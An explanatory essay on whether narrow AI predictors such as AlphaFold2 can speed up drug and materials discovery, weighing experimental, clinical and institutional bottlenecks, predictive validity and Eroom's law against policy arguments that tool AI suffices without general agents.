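# Experimental and human bottlenecks on science accelerated by narrow AI

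## The steps from a prediction to a usable drug or material

Drug and materials researchers spend much of their working time measuring things such as the shape of a protein, how tightly a molecule binds to it, or whether a crystal stays intact when heated. AI systems can now predict many of these measurements far faster than laboratories can check them. Faster predictions don't necessarily bring a drug to patients much sooner, because prediction is only one of many steps, and the others involve cells, animals, patients, factories and regulators. Speeding up one step does little for the whole process if another step is the bottleneck, meaning the one that sets the overall pace.

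### Narrow predictors and general agents

A narrow predictor is an AI system trained for one kind of scientific prediction or design. The best-known is AlphaFold2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It takes a protein's sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chain, and predicts its structure, the positions of its atoms once the chain has folded. Drug designers want structures because a protein's shape largely decides which molecules can bind to it, and finding one by experiment can take months of growing a crystal and X-raying it. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Mao and Yan, 2026) describes AlphaFold2's accuracy as near-experimental. The public database of AlphaFold predictions holds more than 214 million structures, according to the newsletter Deep Phenotype (*Sources & Evidence*, 2026).

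Other narrow predictors design things. A molecule generator, for instance, produces new chemical structures with properties its users ask for. Mao and Yan list the usual measures of its quality, which are the shares of its outputs that obey the rules of chemistry, differ from one another, and do not appear in the training data. A computer can calculate all of these without anybody making a molecule, but none of them shows whether a molecule would help a patient. They lack what researchers call predictive validity, which is how well a score from a model or laboratory test correlates with the outcome that matters. Tests on cells and animals often lack it too, which is one reason so many drugs that pass them fail in people.

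A general agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of research task, using software tools and sometimes robots. Given a disease, it might search the literature, pick a protein to target, run AlphaFold2 on it, write code to rank candidate molecules and send an order to an automated laboratory. A person using a narrow predictor has to choose the input and work out what to do with the output, whereas a general agent makes some of those choices itself.

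### The path of a drug

A drug programme usually starts with a target, most often a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists or biologists look for a molecule that changes what the target does. They then alter the molecule over many rounds until it binds well, lasts long enough in the blood and has little effect on other proteins. They test the best versions on cells and then on animals, looking for signs of benefit and, above all, harm.

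Human trials then begin with Phase I, in which a few dozen volunteers or patients take the drug so that doctors can check its safety and find a dose. Phase II trials look for the first evidence of benefit, typically in a few hundred patients. Phase III trials are larger and try to confirm that benefit, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment. The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, and the regulator's reviewers decide whether to approve the drug. Alongside this work, the company must go from making milligrams in a flask to producing the same product reliably in a factory, which the industry calls scale-up.

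In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of each step using trial contracts, FDA records and published estimates for 2000 to 2018.

| Step | Months until the next step starts | Cash cost for one drug ($ million, 2018) | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68.0% |
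| Phase I | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60.2% |
| Phase II | 27.2 | 21.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase III | 25.9 | 89.3 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% |
| Whole path | 117.1 | 131.8 | 8.5% |

The total is a little under ten years. Because the steps overlap, the table counts from the start of one step to the start of the next; adding up their full lengths would overstate the total by two and a half years. Estimates that count from the choice of a target, which comes earlier, are longer. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give an average of 171 months, or about 14 years.

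Clinical development has, if anything, slowed since those data. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drugmakers, tracks its total length. IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer gives figures of 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025 in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Finding and enrolling the patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Some of the delay falls between trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months, and O'Dwyer blames late decisions and teams that were not ready for the next stage.

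Estimates of the cost of developing a drug depend heavily on the method. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate a cash outlay of $172.7 million for one approved drug, including studies after approval but not the cost of drugs that failed. To include failures, they divided the cost of each step by the chance that a drug at that step reaches the market, which raised the total to $515.8 million. Laboratory and animal tests, for example, cost only $11.8 million per candidate, but with an 8.5% chance of success a company pays for about twelve candidates per approval, or some $139 million. Adding a charge of 11% a year for the money tied up in a project until it pays off brought the total to $879.3 million. On this last measure, the laboratory and animal stage accounts for 40% of the cost of a drug, compared with 7% of the cash outlay, because companies spend that money first and on the most failures.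 Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of $2,671 million per drug in 2025, based on the total research budgets of 20 of the biggest drug companies.

### The chance of approval, and why the published figures differ

The phase success rate is the share of drugs in a trial phase that go on to the next. Multiply the rates together and the result is the chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market. A widely used set for 2011 to 2020 has about 52% for Phase I, 29% for Phase II, 58% for Phase III and 91% for regulatory review:

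0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, gives the exact figure as 7.9% and updates it. For 2014 to 2023, across 10,954 programmes in the same industry database, the success rates were 47.3%, 28.0%, 55.0% and 91.8%, which multiply to 6.7%. The first version of the analysis, from 2014, gave 10.4%, so the baseline has been falling.

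Other counts are higher. A Reuters report carried by KSL in October 2026 gives an approval rate of about 12%, and an analysis of more than 21,000 compounds by Wong, Siah and Lo, cited by Deep Phenotype, gives 13.8%. Sertkaya's table gives 12.5% from Phase I onwards; its 8.5% figure, though close to the 7.9%, counts from before any human trial. *Need for NAMs*, a systematic review, gathered failure rates from 25 publications with samples of 58 to 21,143 drug candidates. *Six decades of evidence*, a reply to a critic of that review, summarises the range of failure rates as 80% to 91% since the 1960s.

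Much of the spread in success rates comes from differences in what people count. Chancellor's database treats one drug under test for two diseases as two programmes, so a company that tests a cancer drug against six types of tumour will usually record several failures before one success. The mix of diseases also matters, because 4.7% of cancer programmes that enter Phase I win approval, compared with 19.1% of programmes for blood disorders. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, argue that multiplying the success rates of each phase introduces biases, and prefer to divide approvals by the number of drugs that entered Phase I.

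A phase success rate depends on companies' decisions as well as on how the drugs perform. In Chancellor's data, the Phase I rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. He attributes this to companies now enrolling patients in Phase I, looking for early signs of benefit and dropping weak candidates before the larger trials. A company with good judgement can therefore have a lower Phase I rate than one that advances every candidate. Comparisons of AI-discovered drugs (a contested label for drugs whose target or molecule was found or designed with substantial help from AI) with "the industry average" need to specify which average they use.

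Phase II, where researchers first test whether a drug works, has the lowest success rate in all of these datasets. Deep Phenotype cites a count by Hwang and colleagues in which 54% of 640 new drugs that entered late, decisive trials failed. Of those failures, 57% were for lack of benefit and 17% were for safety. The molecule often does what its designers intended but doesn't treat the disease.

### The path of a material

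A new material, such as a battery electrode, a catalyst or an alloy, goes through fewer stages than a drug. A narrow predictor estimates from a chemical composition and an arrangement of atoms whether the crystal would be stable and what properties it would have. Chemists then have to synthesise the material, which for many inorganic solids means mixing powders and baking them. They characterise the result, for example by comparing its X-ray diffraction pattern with the one the predicted crystal should give, and measure the property they wanted. If the results are good, engineers work out how to make the material by the tonne at a price customers will pay, and customers test it in their own products before buying.

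Most materials don't need patient trials or the kind of regulatory approval that drugs need, so the early rounds can finish in days. Materials also have no agreed set of phases, so there is no equivalent of the table above. A crystal that a computer predicts to be stable can still fail because nobody finds a recipe for it, or because the recipe works in a crucible but not in a factory.

### Throughput and latency

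Throughput is the number of experiments that finish in a week, and latency is the time one experiment takes from start to result. It's easy to increase throughput without reducing latency.

Suppose a powder has to bake for 24 hours. A chemist who wants to try a hundred unrelated recipes needs a hundred days with one furnace, ten days with ten furnaces, and one day with a hundred. But if each recipe depends on the result of the last, ten recipes take ten days no matter how many furnaces the laboratory has. Cell growth also takes a fixed time. Cells that divide once a day need ten days to multiply a thousandfold, and a second dish produces more cells but doesn't make them divide faster.

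Time that biology or physics fixes in this way is irreducible time, and clinical trials contain a good deal of it. A company can increase throughput by opening the trial at more hospitals, so that patients enrol faster. But a trial that tests whether patients are better off after a year still needs a year from the day the last patient starts treatment.

A predictor can still save time without making the furnace step faster. If better predictions let the chemist find the right recipe on the fourth attempt instead of the tenth, she saves six days. Whether predictions are good enough to reduce the number of attempts in real laboratories is an empirical question.

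### One instant step in a ten-year path

Take a drug's path in round numbers, and suppose that AI makes the design of the molecule instantaneous.

| Years spent on | Design | Cell and animal tests | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Instant design | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The company saves one year out of ten whether the software takes a week or a millisecond, because the other nine years don't depend on the software's speed. It could use the spare capacity to design a hundred molecules instead of one, but then it would need the animals, patients and money to test them all.

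The newsletter Deep Phenotype makes a more detailed version of this calculation, starting when a company has already chosen its candidate molecule. Of 108 months, it assigns 54 to treating and following patients, 16 to regulatory review, 12 to the last tests before human trials and 26 to trial operations, such as opening sites, finding patients and cleaning data. It assumes that AI could remove 40–60% of the time spent on trial operations, 10–25% of the pre-trial work and nothing else, which saves 11% to 17% of the total. It labels this as its own estimate. The calculation leaves out the discovery years, when narrow predictors are used most, and its zero saving on patient follow-up is an assumption.

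Both calculations assume the drug succeeds, but most drugs fail. At Chancellor's success rates, a company needs about 15 drugs in Phase I to get one approval. If better predictions doubled the Phase II success rate from 28% to 56% and the other rates stayed the same, it would need seven or eight. No individual drug would arrive earlier, but the same number of Phase I and Phase II programmes would yield twice as many medicines. Each approval would still need about two programmes in Phase III, where the trials are largest, so twice as many medicines would also require twice as many Phase III patients.

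Francisco Beca, of the trial-simulation company QuantHealth, told Reuters, "We should ask how to run fewer trials that are going to fail." In the same report, Andy Plump, head of research at the drugmaker Takeda, doubted that AI is close to predicting definitively which trials will fail. Industry-wide data don't yet settle the question. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that small companies using AI had a higher success rate in Phase I but not in Phase II. Across the industry, the success rate did not change from the year before, and development times matched the longest of the past decade. But at the usual pace, a molecule designed with AI in 2022 would only now be entering Phase II, so the flat industry-wide results in 2025 are weak evidence against the tools.

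People in this debate mostly accept that narrow AI models are good at the predictions they make. They disagree about whether better predictions alone will bring drugs and materials sooner, whether experiments will continue to limit the pace however good the software gets, or whether speeding up the whole process will require general agents that can also run the other steps.

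## The view that narrow predictors are enough

Some researchers and campaigners think that specialised tools used by human scientists can deliver most of AI's benefits to science without general agents. Several of them came to this view through AI policy. They fear AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and want to show that a world without such systems could still cure diseases. A group of economists reached a related view by asking which parts of research AI does well.

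### The case from AI policy

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument at length in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, last revised March 2025). The essay calls on the world to stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines high capability, generality across many kinds of task and the ability to act autonomously. He calls much of what falls short of that combination Tool AI. AlphaFold2 qualifies because it is capable but narrow. A system that answers questions in every field of science but takes no action itself also qualifies, so his claim covers far more than narrow predictors.

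The essay's chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, argues that such tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". On medicine, Aguirre writes, "We don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", because millions of human scientists already exist and better tools would let them do more. He notes that many of the AI systems that beat people at scientific prediction are narrow and take little computation to train. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model of 2023, so a legal cap on training computation could rule out the largest general systems without affecting tools like AlphaFold. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the language models of GPT-4's generation were already "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Webb's remark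 is a forecast about general language models, so it gives little direct support to the view that narrow predictors are enough.

Aguirre concedes that "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases," but argues that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If people wait and AGI turns out to be necessary, they can build it later, once they know how to do so safely, but a disaster with AGI might be permanent. This argument doesn't depend on narrow tools being as fast as general agents. Someone who thought agents would halve the time to a cancer cure could still accept it, though waiting would then harm many more patients. *We Don't Need AGI for an Amazing Future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that the future could be amazing even if nobody ever learns to make AGI safe.

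*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, makes a weaker claim about science. It calls for laws and treaties to prevent superintelligence (AI vastly more powerful than people) for 20 years. Researchers would then lay the scientific foundations for what the plan calls transformative AI under human control. Its published summary lists an end to disease among the hopes for that future but doesn't claim that narrow tools could achieve it.

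The plan's rules might get in the way of narrow tools. The critic starship006 (2024) lists the plan's four safety conditions, which include a limit on general intelligence and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. AlphaFold2 would stay within the limit on general intelligence. But on a strict reading, a laboratory that used a coding agent to write a better protein predictor would break the ban.

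The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system called "Scientist AI" with two parts, one to generate theories that explain data and one to answer questions using those theories. Both would explicitly measure their own uncertainty, to reduce the risk of confident mistakes. Unlike a narrow predictor, the system could have knowledge as broad as a general agent's, but it would not act in the world. Given the results of ten failed trials for the same disease, for example, it might offer several explanations and a probability for each. People would still have to decide which explanation to test, and then run the trial. Bengio and his co-authors expect the system to help researchers speed up science and to serve as a guardrail against agents that other people build.

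Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at Aguirre's institute, applies the tool argument to cancer. She published her essay *AI vs Cancer* in March 2026 and explained its reasoning in April on a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. She argues that the AI progress patients can already see comes from scientists who build small models on carefully curated data to solve one problem. Her examples are models that find breast cancer on mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, or help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumour.

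Javorsky attributes AlphaFold's success as much to data as to AI. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists around the world had deposited protein sequences and their measured structures for decades. Cancer research has nothing comparable, so she would fund data collection before larger general models. She cites UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for over 20 years. That example also shows how slow the narrow route can be when the data don't exist yet, because a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease ten years ahead needs records of people from ten years before their diagnosis.

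She also contrasts more than $540 billion of spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. This comparison doesn't show that AI spending takes money away from cancer research. Investors who lost interest in data centres might not put the money into oncology.

### AI as a way of searching

The economists' account says much less about danger and more about how research works. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat frontier science as a search through enormous numbers of combinations, and AI as a prediction machine that shows scientists where to look. They divide research into four stages and illustrate them with a team that wants a drug for a malfunctioning protein. The team finds a question (no known small molecule binds to this protein), then an idea (which family of molecules might do so,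 and what would count as success), then a design (a specific molecule to try), and finally it tests that molecule. Scientific productivity, ω, is the product of four terms:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period. β measures how well the team turns existing knowledge into a promising idea, γ is the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests one scientist can run in a period.

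Search is the problem at the idea stage because there are so many possible combinations. A team with A existing ideas can form 2^A − 1 of them, so fifty ideas already give more than a quadrillion. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team can examine only a tiny part of this space, and that the part grows in proportion to A. The chance of finding a usable idea is then 1 − e^(−βA), which is close to βA when βA is small. Expected output per scientist is α(βA)γδ. Dividing by A gives ω, each scientist's contribution to the growth rate of the stock of knowledge.

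Narrow predictors matter most at the design stage. Suppose one molecule out of N binds to a target protein. A team that picks at random has a 1-in-N chance of finding it with each test. A molecule generator that favours the right region raises that chance to γ, and the expected number of tests falls to 1/γ. If each scientist can run 50 tests in a given period and one design in 5,000 succeeds, the team needs 100 scientists to expect one success. If the software raises the success rate to one in 100, the team needs two.

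In the model, this saving is in people rather than time, because each test takes as long as before. The other 98 scientists can form new teams and work on other proteins, and research speeds up overall if they find good questions and ideas of their own.

The product form also makes narrow predictors look more useful than a bottleneck would allow. When four terms multiply, a tenfold gain in γ always raises ω tenfold, even if testing never improves. In a real laboratory, the benefit shrinks. Once software has cut 5,000 tests to ten, cutting them to one saves little, because scientists still have to make the molecule and wait for the result. Agrawal and colleagues say that weakness at any stage can hold back the whole process, but the formula puts no limit on how far raising γ alone can increase ω.

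They borrow from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, three conditions for a problem that AI can solve in this way. The space of combinations must be too large to search exhaustively, the AI must have a clear objective to train towards, and there must be enough real or simulated data. Their "Hassabis hypothesis" is that many otherwise unsolvable problems meet all three conditions. Protein folding meets them, but the question of why a tumour comes back after treatment lacks enough data and arguably a clear objective, which is Javorsky's point about cancer.

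Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain indispensable for at least the next ten years or so. By judgement they mean the ability to see what matters in a situation, weigh conflicting aims and guess at causes when data are scarce. In one of their examples, researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases, for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned whether its candidates would bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A. J. Medford, one of the researchers, replied that they had set out to try new methods, not to identify materials conclusively.

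Part of the evidence for a lasting human advantage is weakening quickly. Agrawal and colleagues predict that a gap between people and AI will persist across the wide range of fields where judgement counts, and they cite the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. But they also report that the best AI scores on the second version of the test rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% in January 2026, not far below the 60% baseline for an individual person. Their prediction may still be right, since puzzles are a poor stand-in for choosing a drug target, but it now rests more on assumption than on test scores.

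They argue that people should be in charge, whatever mix of tools those people use. This is not quite the view that narrow tools are enough, because the aids they consider useful include general language models and systems such as Google's AI co-scientist, which summarises the literature, proposes hypotheses and suggests experiments.

### From cheaper search to fewer failures

Put together, these arguments describe a chain of four steps.

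1. Predictors make search cheap, so scientists can consider millions of candidates before they make one.
2. Scientists therefore run better-chosen experiments. AlphaFold's predicted structures, for instance, can show whether the pocket where a drug should bind is open or blocked.
3. Fewer candidates fail late, after a company has already spent heavily on them.
4. When another step becomes the slowest, researchers build a narrow tool for that one too.

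The first step is the safest. The second depends on whether the predictions hold up in experiments and whether scientists know how to use them. Agrawal and colleagues model this skill separately and find that the gains from better AI rise with the share of scientists who have AI expertise.

The third step is the weakest because it needs predictive validity. The economists' model treats a test of whether a molecule binds as conclusive. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it is a large one in medicine, where lack of benefit causes most late failures. In the count of late trials by Hwang and colleagues, safety accounted for 17% of failures, so a perfect toxicity predictor that removed the unsafe drugs beforehand would have raised the success rate only from 46% to about 51%. To do much better, a tool would have to predict benefit, and the data for that come from patients.

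The claim that narrow tools are enough depends mostly on the fourth step. Javorsky suggests that one future tool might find early signs in the blood of whether a cancer drug is working, and another might lower the cost of making CAR T therapy, a treatment made from living cells that costs more than $400,000 per patient. Each such tool has to meet the Hassabis conditions, and somebody has to notice the slow step, gather the data and build the model. General agents could do some of this work. If coding agents end up writing most of the new predictors, narrow tools would still do the predicting, but the route would also rely on general agents.

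### What its holders concede, and what would test it

None of these writers claims that software can do away with trials. "We can't scale the number of patients in a clinical trial," says Javorsky, adding that cancer and Alzheimer's trials usually need to follow people for five or six years. She says more than 90% of the treatments that work on cancer in mice fail in people, and warns that a surge of new molecules could overwhelm a system that was already struggling. Better predictors also wouldn't solve the financial problem with new antibiotics. Promising ones, including some that AI helped to find, have stalled because doctors must use them sparingly, so companies can't earn back the cost of approval.

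Agrawal and colleagues likewise expect clinical testing and regulation to slow the testing stage in medicine, and physical synthesis to slow it in materials science. They think the effect on overall productivity "may remain muted for a long time".

Given these concessions, the view needs evidence from the later steps of drug development. It would gain support if laboratories with good predictors reached a usable molecule in fewer rounds, or if their drugs did better in Phase II than comparable drugs. A narrow tool that shortened a step outside design, such as a toxicity model that regulators accepted in place of an animal study, would also support it. The view would lose support if the number of candidates rose sharply but approvals did not, after enough years for trials to finish.

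The clearest test would give two groups of scientists the same predictors and give one group a general agent as well. If the group with the agent produced working molecules or materials of the same standard much sooner, narrow tools would not be enough, and Aguirre would have to defend giving up more than he now admits. A tie would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the scientists' own judgement already supplied what the agent could offer, or that both groups spent most of their time waiting for the same experiments.

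## The view that experiments, not predictions, set the pace

Drug companies have had ever cheaper chemistry and faster screening for decades, but for most of that time each new drug cost them more than the last. Researchers who doubt that narrow predictors will speed up science usually start from this record. They think that companies lacked reliable knowledge of what a molecule does in a sick person, which comes from experiments, and that prediction was rarely the bottleneck.

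### Eroom's law

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. Eroom's law, named by spelling "Moore" backwards, is defined in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016). It holds that the number of new drug molecules the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. That is about 6.7 halvings, so a new drug in 2010 took roughly a hundred times as much research money as one in 1950.

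Over part of the same period, the tools improved greatly. After the 1980s and 1990s, a chemist who made molecules in large batches of variants could produce perhaps 800 times as many a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster. The labour needed to work out a protein's structure by X-ray fell to less than a thousandth of what it had been, and robots that test compounds against a protein cut the cost of each test tenfold. Like narrow predictors now, several of these advances gave scientists more molecules to choose from and more protein structures to guide the choice.

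This history doesn't prove that the tools were useless, since costs might have risen even faster without them. New drugs also face tougher competition as old ones lose their patents and become cheap, which Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. The decline has stopped, with approvals picking up after about 2010, but Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, still put the cost of an approved drug at a hundred times its 1950 level.

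### Why a better test can beat a hundred times more candidates

Jack Scannell explains the decline in terms of predictive validity. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues measure this by how well a test predicts usefulness in patients. They count AI models and an experienced chemist's gut feeling as tests, along with cell cultures and animal studies.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified case. A laboratory has N candidate molecules. Each has a true benefit in patients, B, which nobody can see yet, and a score, S, which everybody can. Suppose that both follow a bell curve, measure both in standard deviations from the average, and call the correlation between them r. Then

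B = r × S + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise has nothing to do with the score and averages zero. If the laboratory picks the molecule with the highest score, the noise cancels out on average, which leaves

expected benefit of the pick = r × (expected highest of N scores)

The expected highest score grows very slowly with N. It is 2.51 for a hundred candidates, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying by r gives the expected benefit:

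| Candidates | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates multiplies the expected benefit by about 1.5, while raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 1.7. A laboratory with r = 0.3 would need roughly 40,000 candidates to do as well as one with 100 candidates and r = 0.5. If r is zero, the top scorer out of a million is no better than a molecule picked at random.

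In this table, a molecule generator that only adds candidates moves the laboratory down a column, while a predictor that makes the score a better guide to benefit moves it along a row.

Averages understate the point, because a drug is useful only if its benefit exceeds some threshold. Scannell and his co-authors assume that one candidate in a thousand is good enough, which puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The best-scoring of 10,000 candidates scores about 3.85. If r is 0.4, its likely benefit centres on 1.54 with a spread of 0.92, so it has about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If r is 0.5, the centre rises to 1.93, the spread narrows to 0.87, and the chance nearly doubles. Scannell and his co-authors calculate that a laboratory that kept r at 0.4 would need about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

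The result depends on good candidates being rare. Scannell and colleagues apply it to laboratory and animal work, where fewer than about one candidate in ten would succeed, and say it matters less from Phase I onwards. Scannell and Bosley find that testing more candidates helps a lot when the test is already good but very little when it is poor, so they advise improving the test first.

### Three cases from the history of drugs

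In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes against streptococcal infections in mice and found the compound that became Prontosil, the first useful sulfa drug. The dye that led him to it had no effect on bacteria in a dish. It worked in mice because their bodies converted it into its active form, so a screen without animals would have missed it.

By the late 1990s the industry was testing compounds against individual bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth taking into trials. Many of the compounds that bound the isolated protein probably never built up inside living bacteria, which have barriers that keep chemicals out and pumps that expel them.

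In Scannell and colleagues' model, the best of 200 compounds picked with a test that has a 0.8 correlation with results in people is more likely to work in people than the best of ten million picked with a test that has a 0.2 correlation. Better tests could therefore explain Domagk's success, but the calculation doesn't show that they did, because nobody measured either correlation and the later companies had the harder aim of killing many kinds of bacteria with one drug. Scannell and colleagues answer that the industry found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s, using tests that Domagk would have recognised.

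Stroke research had plenty of animal experiments, but they were misleading. A 2007 review counted at least 883 candidate drugs that had shown some sign of benefit in animals. Researchers tried 97 of them in people with strokes caused by a blocked artery, and only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug tPA clearly worked. With one failed drug, tirilazad, the typical animal got its first dose ten minutes after the stroke and the typical patient got it after five hours, a difference that better molecule design could not have fixed.

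Hepatitis C shows how a good test can speed up drug development. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could barely grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to screen drugs against it. About ten years later, a German group made "replicons", shortened pieces of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably inside cultured cells. Drugmakers used them to refine the first wave of drugs that attack the virus directly, including sofosbuvir, and those drugs cure most patients quickly. Replicons lacked parts of the virus but kept the copying machinery that the drugs had to block.

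Scannell and Bosley use cases like these to form a hypothesis about Eroom's law. A good test finds good drugs, which become cheap generics. Companies then lose interest in the disease and the test falls out of use, as happened with stomach acid. A bad test finds few good drugs, so the disease stays uncured and scientists keep using the test. The average quality of the tests still in use therefore falls, and even a small fall can cancel a large gain in speed. The hypothesis fits the history well, but it is hard to check because predictive validity is difficult to measure. Scannell also sells advice to companies that market laboratory disease models, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

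### Finding a molecule that binds, and finding a drug

Most of the visible progress with narrow predictors has been in finding and designing ligands, which are molecules that bind to a target. A 2026 Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* distinguishes this task from finding a drug. The drug-discovery researcher Andreas Bender led the paper, and his co-authors included Scannell and the physician David Shaywitz. In an essay in *AI in Drug R&D* describing the argument, Shaywitz (2026) writes that public databases hold more than a million known ligands, while there are only thousands of marketed drugs.

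The gap is wide because a drug must not only bind to its target but also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, have tolerable side effects and help the patient. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the failure rate, since chemists make many ligands as research tools or as slight variations on one another and never mean them to become drugs. Even so, a program that produces a thousand new ligands a day adds little if the company already had more ligands than it could afford to develop.

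Bender, Shaywitz and their co-authors also modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different points in drug development. Improving success rates around Phase II helped most, yet AI work is concentrated much earlier, where labelled data are abundant. But those data can be biased. The Perspective's supplement describes a program that learned to tell bitter compounds from others and treated pieces of sugar rings as the sign of bitterness. Natural products often contain sugars and are often bitter, so the program had mostly learned a bias in the collection. That mistake is easy to spot, but other chemical data have similar biases, because chemists tend to make compounds like those they have already made.

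Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, similarly says the industry has become good at making drug molecules but often makes them for the wrong targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in companies' 2024 pipelines involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Michael Santoro (2026), an academic who writes on the drug industry, says drugs fail because either the molecule or the biological hypothesis behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely solved the first problem but made little progress on the second.

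Santoro's account is too simple. As Shaywitz points out, a drug can fail in Phase II even when the target was right, because too little of it reached the diseased tissue or because the trial was badly run. Better chemistry could prevent some of those failures. Santoro also calls molecule design the cheap end of the business, but Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the laboratory and animal stage is costly once failures and the cost of capital are included. Most of that stage is testing, though, and better design would reduce that testing only if companies then tested fewer molecules.

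### Grants, patients and mice

The same argument applies to academic science, where the delays are often more mundane. The geneticist Ran Blekhman lists them in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need years of revision first. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and longer if they must have a rare trait. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and in some disease models the mice must then grow old before they show anything useful. Ethics boards must approve the work, universities' lawyers must agree on who may use which samples, and journals can take months to find reviewers.

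He contrasts these with the tasks that AI speeds up, such as reading the literature, suggesting hypotheses and analysing data. He then makes the bottleneck argument, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If reading and hypothesis-making take 5% of a project's time, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by just under 5%. The economist Charles Jones builds a similar limit into a model of research as a whole.

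The 5% figure is an illustration, and Blekhman gives no measurements of how scientists divide their time. The delays he describes also overlap. A laboratory can wait for next year's grant while it runs this year's experiments, so adding up the waits would overstate how long a discovery takes. Some delays are easier to shorten than others. Nobody can make a mouse age faster without changing what the experiment measures, but a funding agency could decide on grants in four weeks if it chose to, and Blekhman thinks that would help science more than making data analysis ten times faster.

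Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that bet on AI. It announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six modules designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. The example also weakens his argument a little, because it shows that a company with money and a plan can remove many of the delays he lists. But the company can't find out in 24 hours whether a drug slows a chronic disease, because trials in people last at least as long as the disease takes to show a difference.

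### Could AI make the tests better?

Scannell's own mathematics suggests the best reply to this view, which is that AI could raise r instead of adding candidates, and a small rise would help a great deal.

One way to do that is to combine several weak tests. Suppose a laboratory has k tests, each with correlation r to the true benefit and correlation c to each of the others. The average of their scores has a correlation with benefit of

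r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c))

Four tests with r = 0.3 and c = 0.2 together reach 0.47, close to the 0.5 in the table. If c is 0.8, they reach only 0.33. Software that merges four different kinds of evidence, such as genetics, human tissue, animal studies and chemistry, could therefore help a lot, while merging four versions of the same cell experiment would hardly help. Scannell and Bosley found that requiring candidates to pass a second test can even make decisions worse if that test mostly repeats the first and gives little information about benefit.

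Another way is to predict biology that scientists now have to measure. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, argues that the key problem is predicting how human cells respond to any disturbance that causes disease. A model that could do this would help researchers choose targets, where Koller thinks knowledge is most lacking. Greka's programme is a proposal, and its effect on drug success is unknown.

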